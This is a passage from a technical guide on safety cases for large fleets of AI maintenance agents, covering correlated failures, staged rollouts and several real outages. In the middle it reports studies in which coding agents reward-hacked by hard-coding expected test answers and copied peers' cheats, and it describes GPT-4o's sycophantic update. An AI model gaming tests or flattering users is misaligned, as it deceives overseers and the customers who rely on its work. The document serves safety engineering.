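    - Evidence: release records, and trials with deliberately faulty but harmless releases.
    - Refuted if: a faulty release reaches a second cell before the halt.
  - Outage claim: agents remain safe when any shared component stops.
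    - Evidence: tests in which engineers switch off each component in turn.
    - Refuted if: agents make unchecked changes, or more than 500 stay idle for over four hours.
  - Supervision claim: the 40 reviewers keep up when many agents ask for help at once.
    - Evidence: drills with a sudden flood of requests, some of them for harmful changes.
    - Refuted if: reviewers approve the harmful changes, or agents go ahead without an answer.
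  - Intrusion claim: an attacker who breaks into one part cannot command more than 500 agents.
    - Evidence: attack exercises that start from a stolen staff account or a captured agent.
    - Refuted if: the testers get commands accepted in a second cell.
  - Stopping claim: staff can halt the fleet before a fleet loss occurs, without causing another.
    - Evidence: timed drills with the update channel and the usual login switched off.
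    - Refuted if: the halt comes too late, or leaves customers' databases half changed.

One failed drill can refute a claim, but a successful drill supports it only under the conditions of that drill.

The layout also assumes that the five claims cover every important route to a loss. Habli and colleagues recommend a separate "confidence argument" for such assumptions. Here, that argument would match every row of the inventory and every STPA scenario to at least one claim. A reviewer could refute it by finding a way for the fleet to cause a loss while all five claims remained true.

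The company still needs the single-agent case beneath this structure, because the top claim doesn't cover an agent acting alone that damages one customer's database.

### Overlap with reliability engineering

Much of the evidence in the outline would come from ordinary reliability work, and it would be wasteful to produce it twice. Cloud companies already stage their rollouts, test backups and rehearse outages. An experienced engineer may therefore object that all this is ordinary reliability work, which is partly right.

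Reliability, however, measures whether a system does what its designers specified, and the specification may be unsafe. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineers once concentrated on failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe, but have had to examine the intended behaviour of autonomous systems as well. A gateway could answer 99.99% of requests on time and still allow agents to delete live databases if nobody wrote a rule against it.

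The two aims can also conflict. If the gateway stops, letting the agents work unchecked keeps availability high, but making them wait may be safer. A reliability team can make that choice well, but its usual targets don't specify how much harm customers will accept to have fewer interruptions.

A company with a good reliability team may therefore have most of the test records but few of the limits. It might know, for example, that it can roll back a release in 20 minutes. At the example fleet's pace, the agents would complete about 7,000 tasks in that time, and someone still has to decide whether customers could tolerate the damage if those tasks went wrong.

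## Calculating the risk when failures are correlated

The limits in the top claim are chances per year, but a company's test records usually contain failure rates per task. Converting per-task rates into yearly chances requires assuming either that tasks fail independently or that they fail together. For the example fleet, assuming that they fail together can raise the yearly chance of a mass wrong action from practically zero to almost one in three.

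### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose the company tests its agent on 300,000 tasks and finds no harmful change. If each task fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^300,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 300,000 = 1 in 100,000

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The fleet does 500,000 tasks a day, so the bound allows an average of five harmful changes a day.

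Two very different fleets can both average five failures a day. In one, each task fails independently with a 1-in-100,000 chance, and most days have between two and eight failures. In the other, nothing fails for 999 days, and on the thousandth a shared fault makes 1% of that day's tasks fail, causing 5,000 failures.

| Harmful changes in one day | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
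| At least 1 | 993 days in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| At least 10 | 32 days in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| At least 20 | 1 day in about 8,000 years | 1 day in 1,000 |
| At least 1,000 | Never, for practical purposes | 1 day in 1,000 |

A graph can show the size of the daily loss on the horizontal axis and how often the loss is at least that large on the vertical axis. The line for independent failures starts near the top and falls almost to zero before 20. The line for the shared fault is very low but stays flat until about 5,000. The area under each line is the mean daily loss, which is five in both cases.

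Only the second fleet could make the top claim false. On the bad day, when 1% of tasks fail, an agent that does 50 tasks has a 39% chance of at least one failure, so about 3,900 agents would be involved. The company allows at most a 1% chance per year of harm involving more than 500 agents from a single cause. A fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 has a 31% chance of occurring within a year. To stay within the limit, it could occur only about once a century.

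The clean test does little to rule out the shared fault. If the company ran all 300,000 test tasks on one day, the fleet with the shared fault would pass 999 times in 1,000, while the fleet with independent failures would pass only one time in 20. The shared fault depends on the day's conditions, and a one-day test samples those only once.

### The beta-factor model

Most real fleets probably have failures of both kinds. Reliability engineers describe the mixture with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to the engineer Karl Fleming and notes that it is still the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. The model splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

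λ = λ(independent) + λ(common), and β = λ(common) / λ

The basic beta-factor model assumes that every common-cause event disables the whole group. If a company adds a second permission gateway, and each gateway wrongly allows one deletion command in 1,000, the chance that both wrongly allow the same command is about β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]², where *p* = 0.001 and β is the fraction of each gateway's failures that have a common cause.

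| β | Chance that both gateways allow the command | Improvement over one gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.005 | 1 in 167,000 | 167 times |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 times |
| 0.46 | 1 in 2,200 | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | None |

Even at β = 0.05, common causes account for 98% of the cases in which both gateways fail. Unless β is tiny, adding the second gateway cuts the probability of failure by a factor of roughly 1/β, regardless of how reliable each gateway is.

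The same arithmetic works for the fleet. If a tenth of its five daily failures came from the shared fault, the fault would strike one day in 10,000 and have a 3.6% chance of striking within a year. β would have to stay below about 0.028 to meet the 1% limit. The company also has to state how large a shared failure could be, because β doesn't determine that. A fault that made every task fail would produce an average of five failures a day even if it struck only one day in 100,000.

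For conventional equipment, engineers estimate β with a structured checklist. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports that under IEC 61508, β is expected to be roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. No comparable range exists for language models. The closest evidence comes from panels of AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole set.

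Ghanem and Al-Bander use a result of this kind to derive a β of about 0.46 for models from different vendors. They call the figure "indicative, not established", because judging answers differs from auditing an agent. They also assume that each judge misses 10% of faults, and 0.46 is the largest value that fits the data. For models of the same family, they assume values of 0.70 to 0.90, which no one has measured.

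A standard value for the share of common failures may take a long time to establish. The share changes with the task and the pair of models, and vendors replace models far more often than manufacturers redesign safety relays.

### Separately written programs fail on the same hard inputs

Having separate teams write the same program may not give as low a β as engineers once hoped. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even teams that never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some are hard for everyone.

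Suppose 1 task in 100 is hard, and every program has a 10% chance of failing a hard task but never fails an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 task in 1,000. Multiplying the rates for two programs gives an estimate that both fail on 1 task in a million. But both fail on 10% × 10%, or 1 in 100, of the hard tasks. Since 1 task in 100 is hard, the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate.

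Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the result to an AI that writes code and another that checks it:

chance that a flaw escapes = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures whether the checker tends to fail on the same tasks as the writer. It is positive if both struggle with the same code, and negative if the checker is most reliable on the tasks where the writer fails most. When it is negative, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory and showed that deliberately using different methods can, in principle, make the covariance negative.

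John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program from the same specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before it ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, mostly because of a few kinds of geometry mistake.

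In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They had 23 models, in five coding tools, each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

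The most common error was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs computed the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes larger. Programs from different tools and in all three languages contained this mistake, so a company that varied only the tool or the language could easily have missed it.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined the programs into every possible group of three and took the majority answer. The average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million inputs. This drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two sound partners can always outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, close to the 429 of a single program at the 95th percentile.

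A safety case could reasonably credit extra versions with protection against a mistake made in only one program, but it should give them almost no credit where the specification is hard or ambiguous. The ratio of 429 to 115 doesn't apply to software maintenance, since the experiment used a single specification and one program from each configuration.

### How much credit a second model deserves

Redundancy improves reliability least when all the answers come from the same model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Majority voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from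 one model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a second opinion would be most useful.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why models can fail together. Some errors depend on chance during training, and retraining may avoid them. Others arise because the training data contained no example of a rare case. Any number of models trained on those data can fail on that case, and only more data reliably helps. If 10,000 agents run one model whose training data lacked a certain database format, a second agent checking the first is unlikely to catch errors caused by that gap.

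A model from another vendor should do better, but it is hard to say how much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

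That conclusion is too strong, because both errors in a pair are calculated by subtracting the same outcome from a forecast. Two unconnected forecasters who always answer close to 50% would both be off by about +0.5 when the outcome is no and −0.5 when it is yes, so their errors would correlate almost perfectly. So a correlation of 0.8 doesn't imply a β of 0.8. The study is a reason not to treat agreement between vendors' models as independent confirmation on questions of judgement, but it can't supply a number for a safety case, and its models are several generations old.

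The vendor's name may be a poor guide when choosing a second model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two models' answers share many patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space. They then measured how often each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. This score fell from 0.167 for the least diverse pairs to 0.086 for the most diverse. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted the score on their own.

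A company could use such a measurement to shortlist a second model, which might roughly halve the shared errors. It still couldn't call the two models' errors independent, since even the most diverse pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The relationship was also fairly weak. Its direction was the same on all ten benchmarks, but it was statistically significant on only four. Tieman and Markou didn't test agents with tools.

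Progress in AI may reduce the value of a second model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measured different things, so it makes sense for an operator to recheck how much its models' failures overlap after every model change.

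Adding a third, fourth or tenth model helps little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, with β at 0.46, if one reviewer misses 10% of faults, a pair misses 4.9%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't lower that below 4.6%, while two fully independent reviewers would miss only 1%.

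Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen gave 67 models a set of competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them, whereas the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but operators should count joint failures directly.

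Ghanem proposes a practical way to measure how correlated the failures of a writer and a checker are. The company gives the checker known flaws, some from the agents' own work and some from elsewhere, and compares the miss rates. If the checker misses 20% of the agents' own flaws and 5% of the others, the ratio is 4, and the safety case should use the 20% rate. The same test works for a monitoring model, which may share the agents' blind spots.

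### When failures spread from one instance to another

Instances can also fail together because one copies another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. It lists this separately from "monoculture collapse", which comes from shared weaknesses.

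The best evidence on copying comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to cheat, for example by writing code that just returns the answer the test expects, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted.

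| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The last row is the most worrying for a fleet operator. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw one of these cheats also cheated. Rejecting the code didn't prevent further cheating because it stayed in the record, where other agents could learn from it how to pass the test.

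Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share at 12%.

How far cheating spreads depends on how many agents see each cheat. If *m* agents see it and each copies it with probability *c*, one cheat leads to *mc* new ones on average. As long as *mc* is below 1, the outbreak ends after reaching an average of 1/(1 − *mc*) agents, including the first. With six readers, a copying rate of 10% produces an average of 2.5 cheating agents, and 15% produces ten. Above about 17%, cheating can keep growing until few agents are left to copy it. Nagaraj and Lee give the same threshold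 for the spread of a compromise. The 44% in the networks is far above it, though some of those agents had several cheating neighbours.

Some fleets would behave differently. About four-fifths of the agents ran a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The company therefore has to repeat the test with its own model and shared records, because the 7% and 94% figures may not apply to its agents.

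If the agents do copy, the company can keep a separate record for each cell, so that agents in one cell can't pick up bad habits from another. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and sending warnings before the work is accepted. Two honest warnings nearly eliminated cheating when the record had no label, but after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody appears to have tested this.

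### When the correlation is unknown

An operator that can't measure β can still calculate the risk for every value from 0 to 1 and see whether the decision changes. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, did this for three models that read hazard statements from chemical records and voted on the result. The upper estimate of the system's failure rate rose only from 6.1% with no shared failures to 7.1% with the maximum. The best model rarely failed, so it had few failures to share with the others. The voting program mattered more. If it failed on 5% of requests, the upper estimate rose from 6.1% to 10.8% even without shared failures. The trial covered just nine substances, but it shows that an unknown correlation sometimes makes little difference.

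The example fleet meets the 1% limit only if β is below 0.028, and no evidence supports so low a value for 10,000 agents that run one model. The company could test more tasks to lower its overall failure rate, but the tests would provide little evidence about the shared fault unless they covered many different conditions. The company also cannot safely compromise on a value from the middle of the range.

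The cautious course is to set β to 1 wherever instances share a component, and to give a second model no credit unless its miss rate has been measured on the agents' own flaws. The NRC uses similar reasoning when it postulates a shared software fault. With β at 1 and the failure rate at its upper bound, the yearly chance of a mass wrong action is 31%, so the company has to base its argument on how large the loss would be instead of how likely it is.

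Separate cells can reduce the number of harmful changes that one fault causes without changing the daily average. Suppose each of the 20 cells had its own fault, which struck one day in 1,000 and made 1% of that cell's tasks fail. The fleet would still average five harmful changes a day, but each fault would cause about 250 instead of 5,000. Separation doesn't limit the damage from faults in components that the cells share, such as the model.

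When instances share a model, the company needs a safeguard that works differently from the model. Ghanem recommends fixed rules and conventional analysis tools where they exist, because they don't depend on a language model's judgment of what looks safe. But rules miss damage that their writers didn't foresee, so the company can't rely on them alone.

The remaining option is to stop the harm early. If a fault makes 1% of tasks fail, the fleet produces about 3.5 harmful changes a minute and passes the 500-agent limit after roughly two and a half hours. Staff could realistically notice and halt the fleet in that time. If the fault makes every task fail, the fleet passes the limit in about 90 seconds, and only an automatic halt would be fast enough.

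## Showing that a bad update cannot reach the whole fleet

The update claim for the example fleet is that staff will detect the harm from a bad release and halt it before it spreads beyond one cell. If the worst releases went to every agent at once, they would pass that limit in about 90 seconds. The usual protection is therefore a staged rollout, in which the operator releases a change to a small part of the fleet first and extends it to more agents only if no harm appears. This works only if every change goes through the stages and any harm appears while the release is still in the first stage.

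### What counts as an update

For the safety case, an update is any change to an agent's code, model, prompts, tool descriptions, gateway rules, time limits or feature switches, or to any data file it reads. The agent's behaviour depends on all of these, though engineers tend to use the word "release" only for new code or a new model. The company should give each complete combination one version number and record that number beside every action in the logs. If customers start losing data, staff can then see which combination the agents involved were running.

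The company first gives a new combination to 100 agents in one cell, then to the rest of that cell, then to the other cells in groups. Old and new versions run side by side during the rollout, so engineers have to check that they can work together. Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss, for instance, began with an update that left old code on one server.

The release team writes the stop criteria before the release, because people who have worked on a change for weeks can usually find a reason to continue. For the example fleet, the criteria might be one confirmed harmful change, twice the usual number of requests for help, or ten minutes without monitoring data. A program should halt the rollout when any of these occurs, without waiting for a meeting.

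The company also needs a tested way to restore the previous version. If a rollback takes 20 minutes, the 100 agents in the first stage complete about 70 tasks in that time, while the whole fleet would complete about 7,000. A rollback restores the agents but not the customers' databases, so the company needs backups of those.

### What the first stage can detect

The first 100 agents do 5,000 tasks a day. If a release makes each task fail with probability *p*, staff need about 3/*p* tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The upper bound on the agents' failure rate came from the same arithmetic. The table shows how long the agents take to do that many tasks.

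| Share of tasks that fail | Tasks needed | 1% of the fleet | One full cell | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.4 hours | 17 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 14 hours | 3 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 days | 29 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 60 days | 12 days | 14 hours |
| None until an absent trigger occurs | No number is enough | Never | Never | Never |

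The company's limit for a fleet loss is one cell, so it can run the update on the whole first cell to gather evidence faster. Running 100 agents for one day and all 500 for five days gives 130,000 tasks, enough to show a fault that hits 1 task in 43,000.

These times are optimistic because they assume that the old version never fails. Suppose 1% of tasks already end in a broken test, and the release raises that to 2%. Staff need about 1,550 tasks to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. Running that many tasks in the first stage takes seven and a half hours instead of an hour and a half.

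Ordinary failures also affect how strict a stop criterion can be. Suppose the old version makes a harmful change in 1 task in 100,000, which is the upper bound from the company's tests. Six days at 1% of the fleet would then have a 26% chance of producing at least one such change, even if the new release is no worse. The company could wait for two harmful changes before it halts. But it would then need nine and a half days instead of six to have a 95% chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 fault, and the chance of a false halt in that time would still be 8%. Stopping at the first harmful change is probably better, because an unnecessary halt in the first stage only delays the release.

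The table also assumes that someone notices a failure at once. If customers take three days to discover damaged records, a 1-in-100 fault across the whole fleet will have caused 15,000 harmful changes, involving about 7,800 agents. The same fault confined to the first stage will have caused 150, involving about 78 agents. The first stage therefore has to last longer than it takes to discover the harm, even if the agents finish the required number of tasks sooner.

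A stage cannot reveal a fault whose trigger never occurs during it, however long it lasts. A six-day stage has about a one-in-five chance of including the end of a month, when many customers close their books. If only 20 agents in the fleet work with a rare database format, a random 1% of the fleet has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The company can improve these odds by putting a mix of customers in the first cell and creating known triggers, for example by setting a test cell's clock to the last day of the month.

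### Data and settings that skipped the stages

Three large outages in 2024 and 2025 began with data or settings that reached almost every machine at once, although two of the companies had tested the code that read them or released that code in stages.

CrowdStrike's security software, called a sensor, runs on customers' computers and receives frequent data files that describe new kinds of attack. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Early rules accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never had to look for a 21st value. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*, this is partly why testing and the first several deployments missed the mismatch.

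On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that checked a 21st field, which was missing from the sensor's list. The sensor read past the end of the list and crashed Windows, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). A bug in the program that checks new rules had let this one through, and the magazine Intelligent Tech Channels reports that the company released it partly because earlier rules of the same type had worked. The crash disabled millions of Windows devices, and many had to be repaired by hand because a crashed computer could not download a correction. By July 29, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike's fixes included checking the number of fields, deploying rules in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive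 them.

A staged rollout did not prevent Google's cloud outage of June 12, 2025, because the faulty code never ran during the rollout. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks requests against customers' policies and quotas. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the new code went out region by region but needed a particular policy change to activate it. The change that activated it contained blank fields. Google's database copied that change around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

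Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had a "red-button" switch to turn off the faulty code within 40, according to Cyber Security News. During recovery, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed. The usual remedy is to make copies wait a random, increasing time before each retry.

Google believes that a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for one group at a time, would have exposed the fault in staging, but this is true only if someone had also tested a policy that activated the code. Without that test, the flag would have protected the other regions only if the blank fields had arrived before Google turned the code on everywhere. Google therefore needed to roll out the policy data in stages too.

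Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025 began with a change to database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated traffic. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine on its network, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. The outage also locked customers out of Cloudflare's dashboard. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports that staff first suspected an attack. After finding the cause, they stopped the file from spreading and restored an earlier version. Traffic was mostly flowing again about three hours after the outage began.

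Even a short first stage would probably have caught the bad data in all three cases, because the software crashed soon after reading it. Changes can spread through an AI fleet similarly quickly, for example through a gateway rule that takes effect everywhere when an engineer saves it, or a shared document that all the agents consult. But an agent that misreads a document may not crash, so the harm could take much longer to notice.

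To support the update claim, the company should list every way that a change can reach two cells within an hour and, for each one, either add rollout stages or explain why it has none. The list should include changes that programs make. At Cloudflare, a program generated the file that caused the outage, using a database whose permissions had changed.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

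Some faults pass through every stage of a release and have no effect until particular conditions occur, sometimes months later. Engineers call these latent defects. In July 2026 Microsoft installed one on the network gateway servers that carry connections to its email service, Exchange Online, and to many other Microsoft 365 products. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, describes a careful release in which the update spread over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

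The defect caused lock contention, in which many processes wait for the same locked resource and work piles up. The problem is worse on newer servers, which have more processor cores. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

Reduced server capacity, a shift of Teams traffic and peak North American demand then coincided on November 12, according to Microsoft's final report (2026). Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved automatically to the gateway that also served Exchange Online because of a problem elsewhere. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which the final report attributes to planned maintenance, although the preliminary report had blamed an unrelated fault. Microsoft says this combination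 was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

When overloaded servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their work to healthy ones, which then failed in the same way. Each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic than usual when 14% of servers are missing, and five times the usual traffic when 80% are missing. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault stopped them from working.

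The table combines times from Information Age, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to the Exchange Online gateway; a few servers later fail |
| 16:20 | Customers begin to lose access to email |
| Within two hours | More than 80% of gateway servers stop responding |
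| 19:20 | Engineers realise that traffic has not grown and that servers are missing |
| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass the problem have not worked |
| November 13, 07:20 | Engineers start to install a fix, beginning with Asia Pacific |
| 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | The disruption ends |

Microsoft's usual ways of undoing a release didn't help, because the company designed them for recent changes and the faulty code was months old. Restarting servers didn't help either, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as it returned. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) describes how they took servers offline in groups, installed the update and gradually returned them to service.

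A slower rollout in July would almost certainly not have caught the defect, because even one that took twice as many weeks would have finished long before November. A load test on the newest servers, with some capacity removed and Teams traffic added, would have had a much better chance of catching it. The example company should run each release in its first cell at several times the normal load, on every type of machine it uses and with part of the cell switched off.

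The ability to roll back an update can also expire. Engineers may build later releases on top of the faulty one, so that removing it breaks them, and an outside vendor may have retired the previous model. The company should keep a separate off switch for each risky change for at least a year, the period the safety case's top claim covers, and test the old switches as well as the new ones. If the vendor will support an old model for only three months, the safety case should state that the company can roll back to that model only during that time.

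### Model updates that make the figures look better

The data faults at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare caused crashes, which are easy to see. A worse AI model usually keeps answering, and people may even prefer its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI had run its usual tests on the update, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. None of its deployment tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later, after changing the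 model's instructions as a stopgap. The full rollback took about a day.

A larger or longer trial might have made the update look even better, because people tend to like flattery. The release team for a maintenance fleet could similarly mistake a drop in requests for help for an improvement. If a new prompt made agents less cautious, they would send fewer tasks to the 40 reviewers, and the fleet would look more efficient on the dashboard. A large fall in requests should therefore stop a release, just as a large rise does. The team should also treat it as a reason to pause when an expert is uneasy about an update but can't explain why, since this may be the only sign of a harm that nobody thought to measure.

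Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that lasted much longer. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic balancing on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Late in August, a faulty server setting made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third bug, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

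At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 375 requests would have given a 95% chance of seeing an obvious error if every misrouted request had produced one. The first stage of the example fleet does that many tasks in less than two hours. Anthropic didn't fix the routing error until September 4. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the three bugs produced confusing, overlapping symptoms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about.

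Anthropic's customers could have specified the same model throughout and still received different behaviour, so fixing the version number in a contract isn't enough for the example company. The company can give the vendor's model the same few hundred maintenance tasks every day, in an isolated copy of a customer's system, and compare the results with the previous week's. This would probably catch a large change, but at 300 tasks a day the company would need 100 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 task in 10,000.

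### Urgent security fixes

A security fix can't always wait six days, because attackers may already be using the flaw it closes. Suppose attackers have a 0.5% chance per day of taking control of the fleet until the company installs a fix, and 1 urgent fix in 200 would cause a mass wrong action if it went everywhere at once. Even if staging caught every bad fix, one day of staging would add as much risk as it removed. Six days would add about a 3% chance of a takeover, which is three times the company's yearly limit for a hostile command.

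The company can keep the stages but shorten them. Trying the fix in one full cell for 20 minutes gives attackers an extra chance of only 0.007% and has a better than 95% chance of revealing a fault that hits 1 task in 100. Staff would miss rarer faults, but those also take longer to become a fleet loss. A 1-in-10,000 fault would need about ten days to involve more than 500 agents, so the company could keep looking for it after the fix has reached every cell.

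CrowdStrike sent its faulty rule through a channel built to protect customers quickly against new attacks. Running the rule on a small group of computers for a few minutes first would probably have revealed the crash.

Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, 2025, less than three weeks after the one in November, while protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By Cloudflare's account, engineers were releasing the protection gradually, but an internal testing tool didn't support the change. They turned the tool off through a settings system that updates the whole network within seconds, which exposed an old bug and disrupted about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. An emergency procedure therefore needs to cover supporting changes as well as the main fix, even when they look as harmless as turning off a testing tool.

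A temporary restriction is sometimes safer than a new release. If attackers are exploiting one of the agents' tools, the company can withdraw permission to use that tool while it tests a repair. The worst likely result is that many agents stop work. The company accepts a 10% yearly chance of such a mass stoppage, but only a 1% yearly chance of a mass wrong action. It should still try the restriction in one cell first, because agents that lose a tool halfway through a database change may leave the database unusable.

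The safety case should state who may use the emergency procedure and the shortest stage they may choose, and it should record every use. If engineers sent half of last year's changes through the emergency procedure, the update claim has to rest on that procedure's 20-minute trial, because that is how the company releases much of its software.

### Evidence for the update claim

Published accounts of outages can't show how often staged rollouts work, because a company that stops a bad release at 1% of its fleet seldom has reason to write about it. The operator's own release records are better evidence if they include the releases it halted and the faults it discovered later.

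The company can add trials with releases that are deliberately faulty but harmless. The incidents suggest what to try.

| Trial release | Incident it resembles | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that uses a field no earlier rule has used | CrowdStrike | The checking program rejects it |
| A policy with a blank field | Google Cloud | The gateway keeps the previous policy and raises an alarm |
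| A data file twice its usual size | Cloudflare | Agents keep the last good file, and the new one stays in the first cell |
| A change that slows agents only under heavy load | Microsoft 365 | The load test reveals it before the second cell |
| A prompt that makes agents ask for less help | GPT-4o | The fall in requests halts the release |

The release engineers on duty shouldn't know which releases are trials. If they stop ten out of ten trial releases in the first cell, the company can be 95% confident that the procedure catches at least 74% of faults like the ones tested. To raise that 74% to 95%, the engineers would have to stop 59 out of 59. Neither result applies to kinds of faults that the trials didn't include.

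With this evidence, the company can replace its broad update claim with one that it has some chance of defending:

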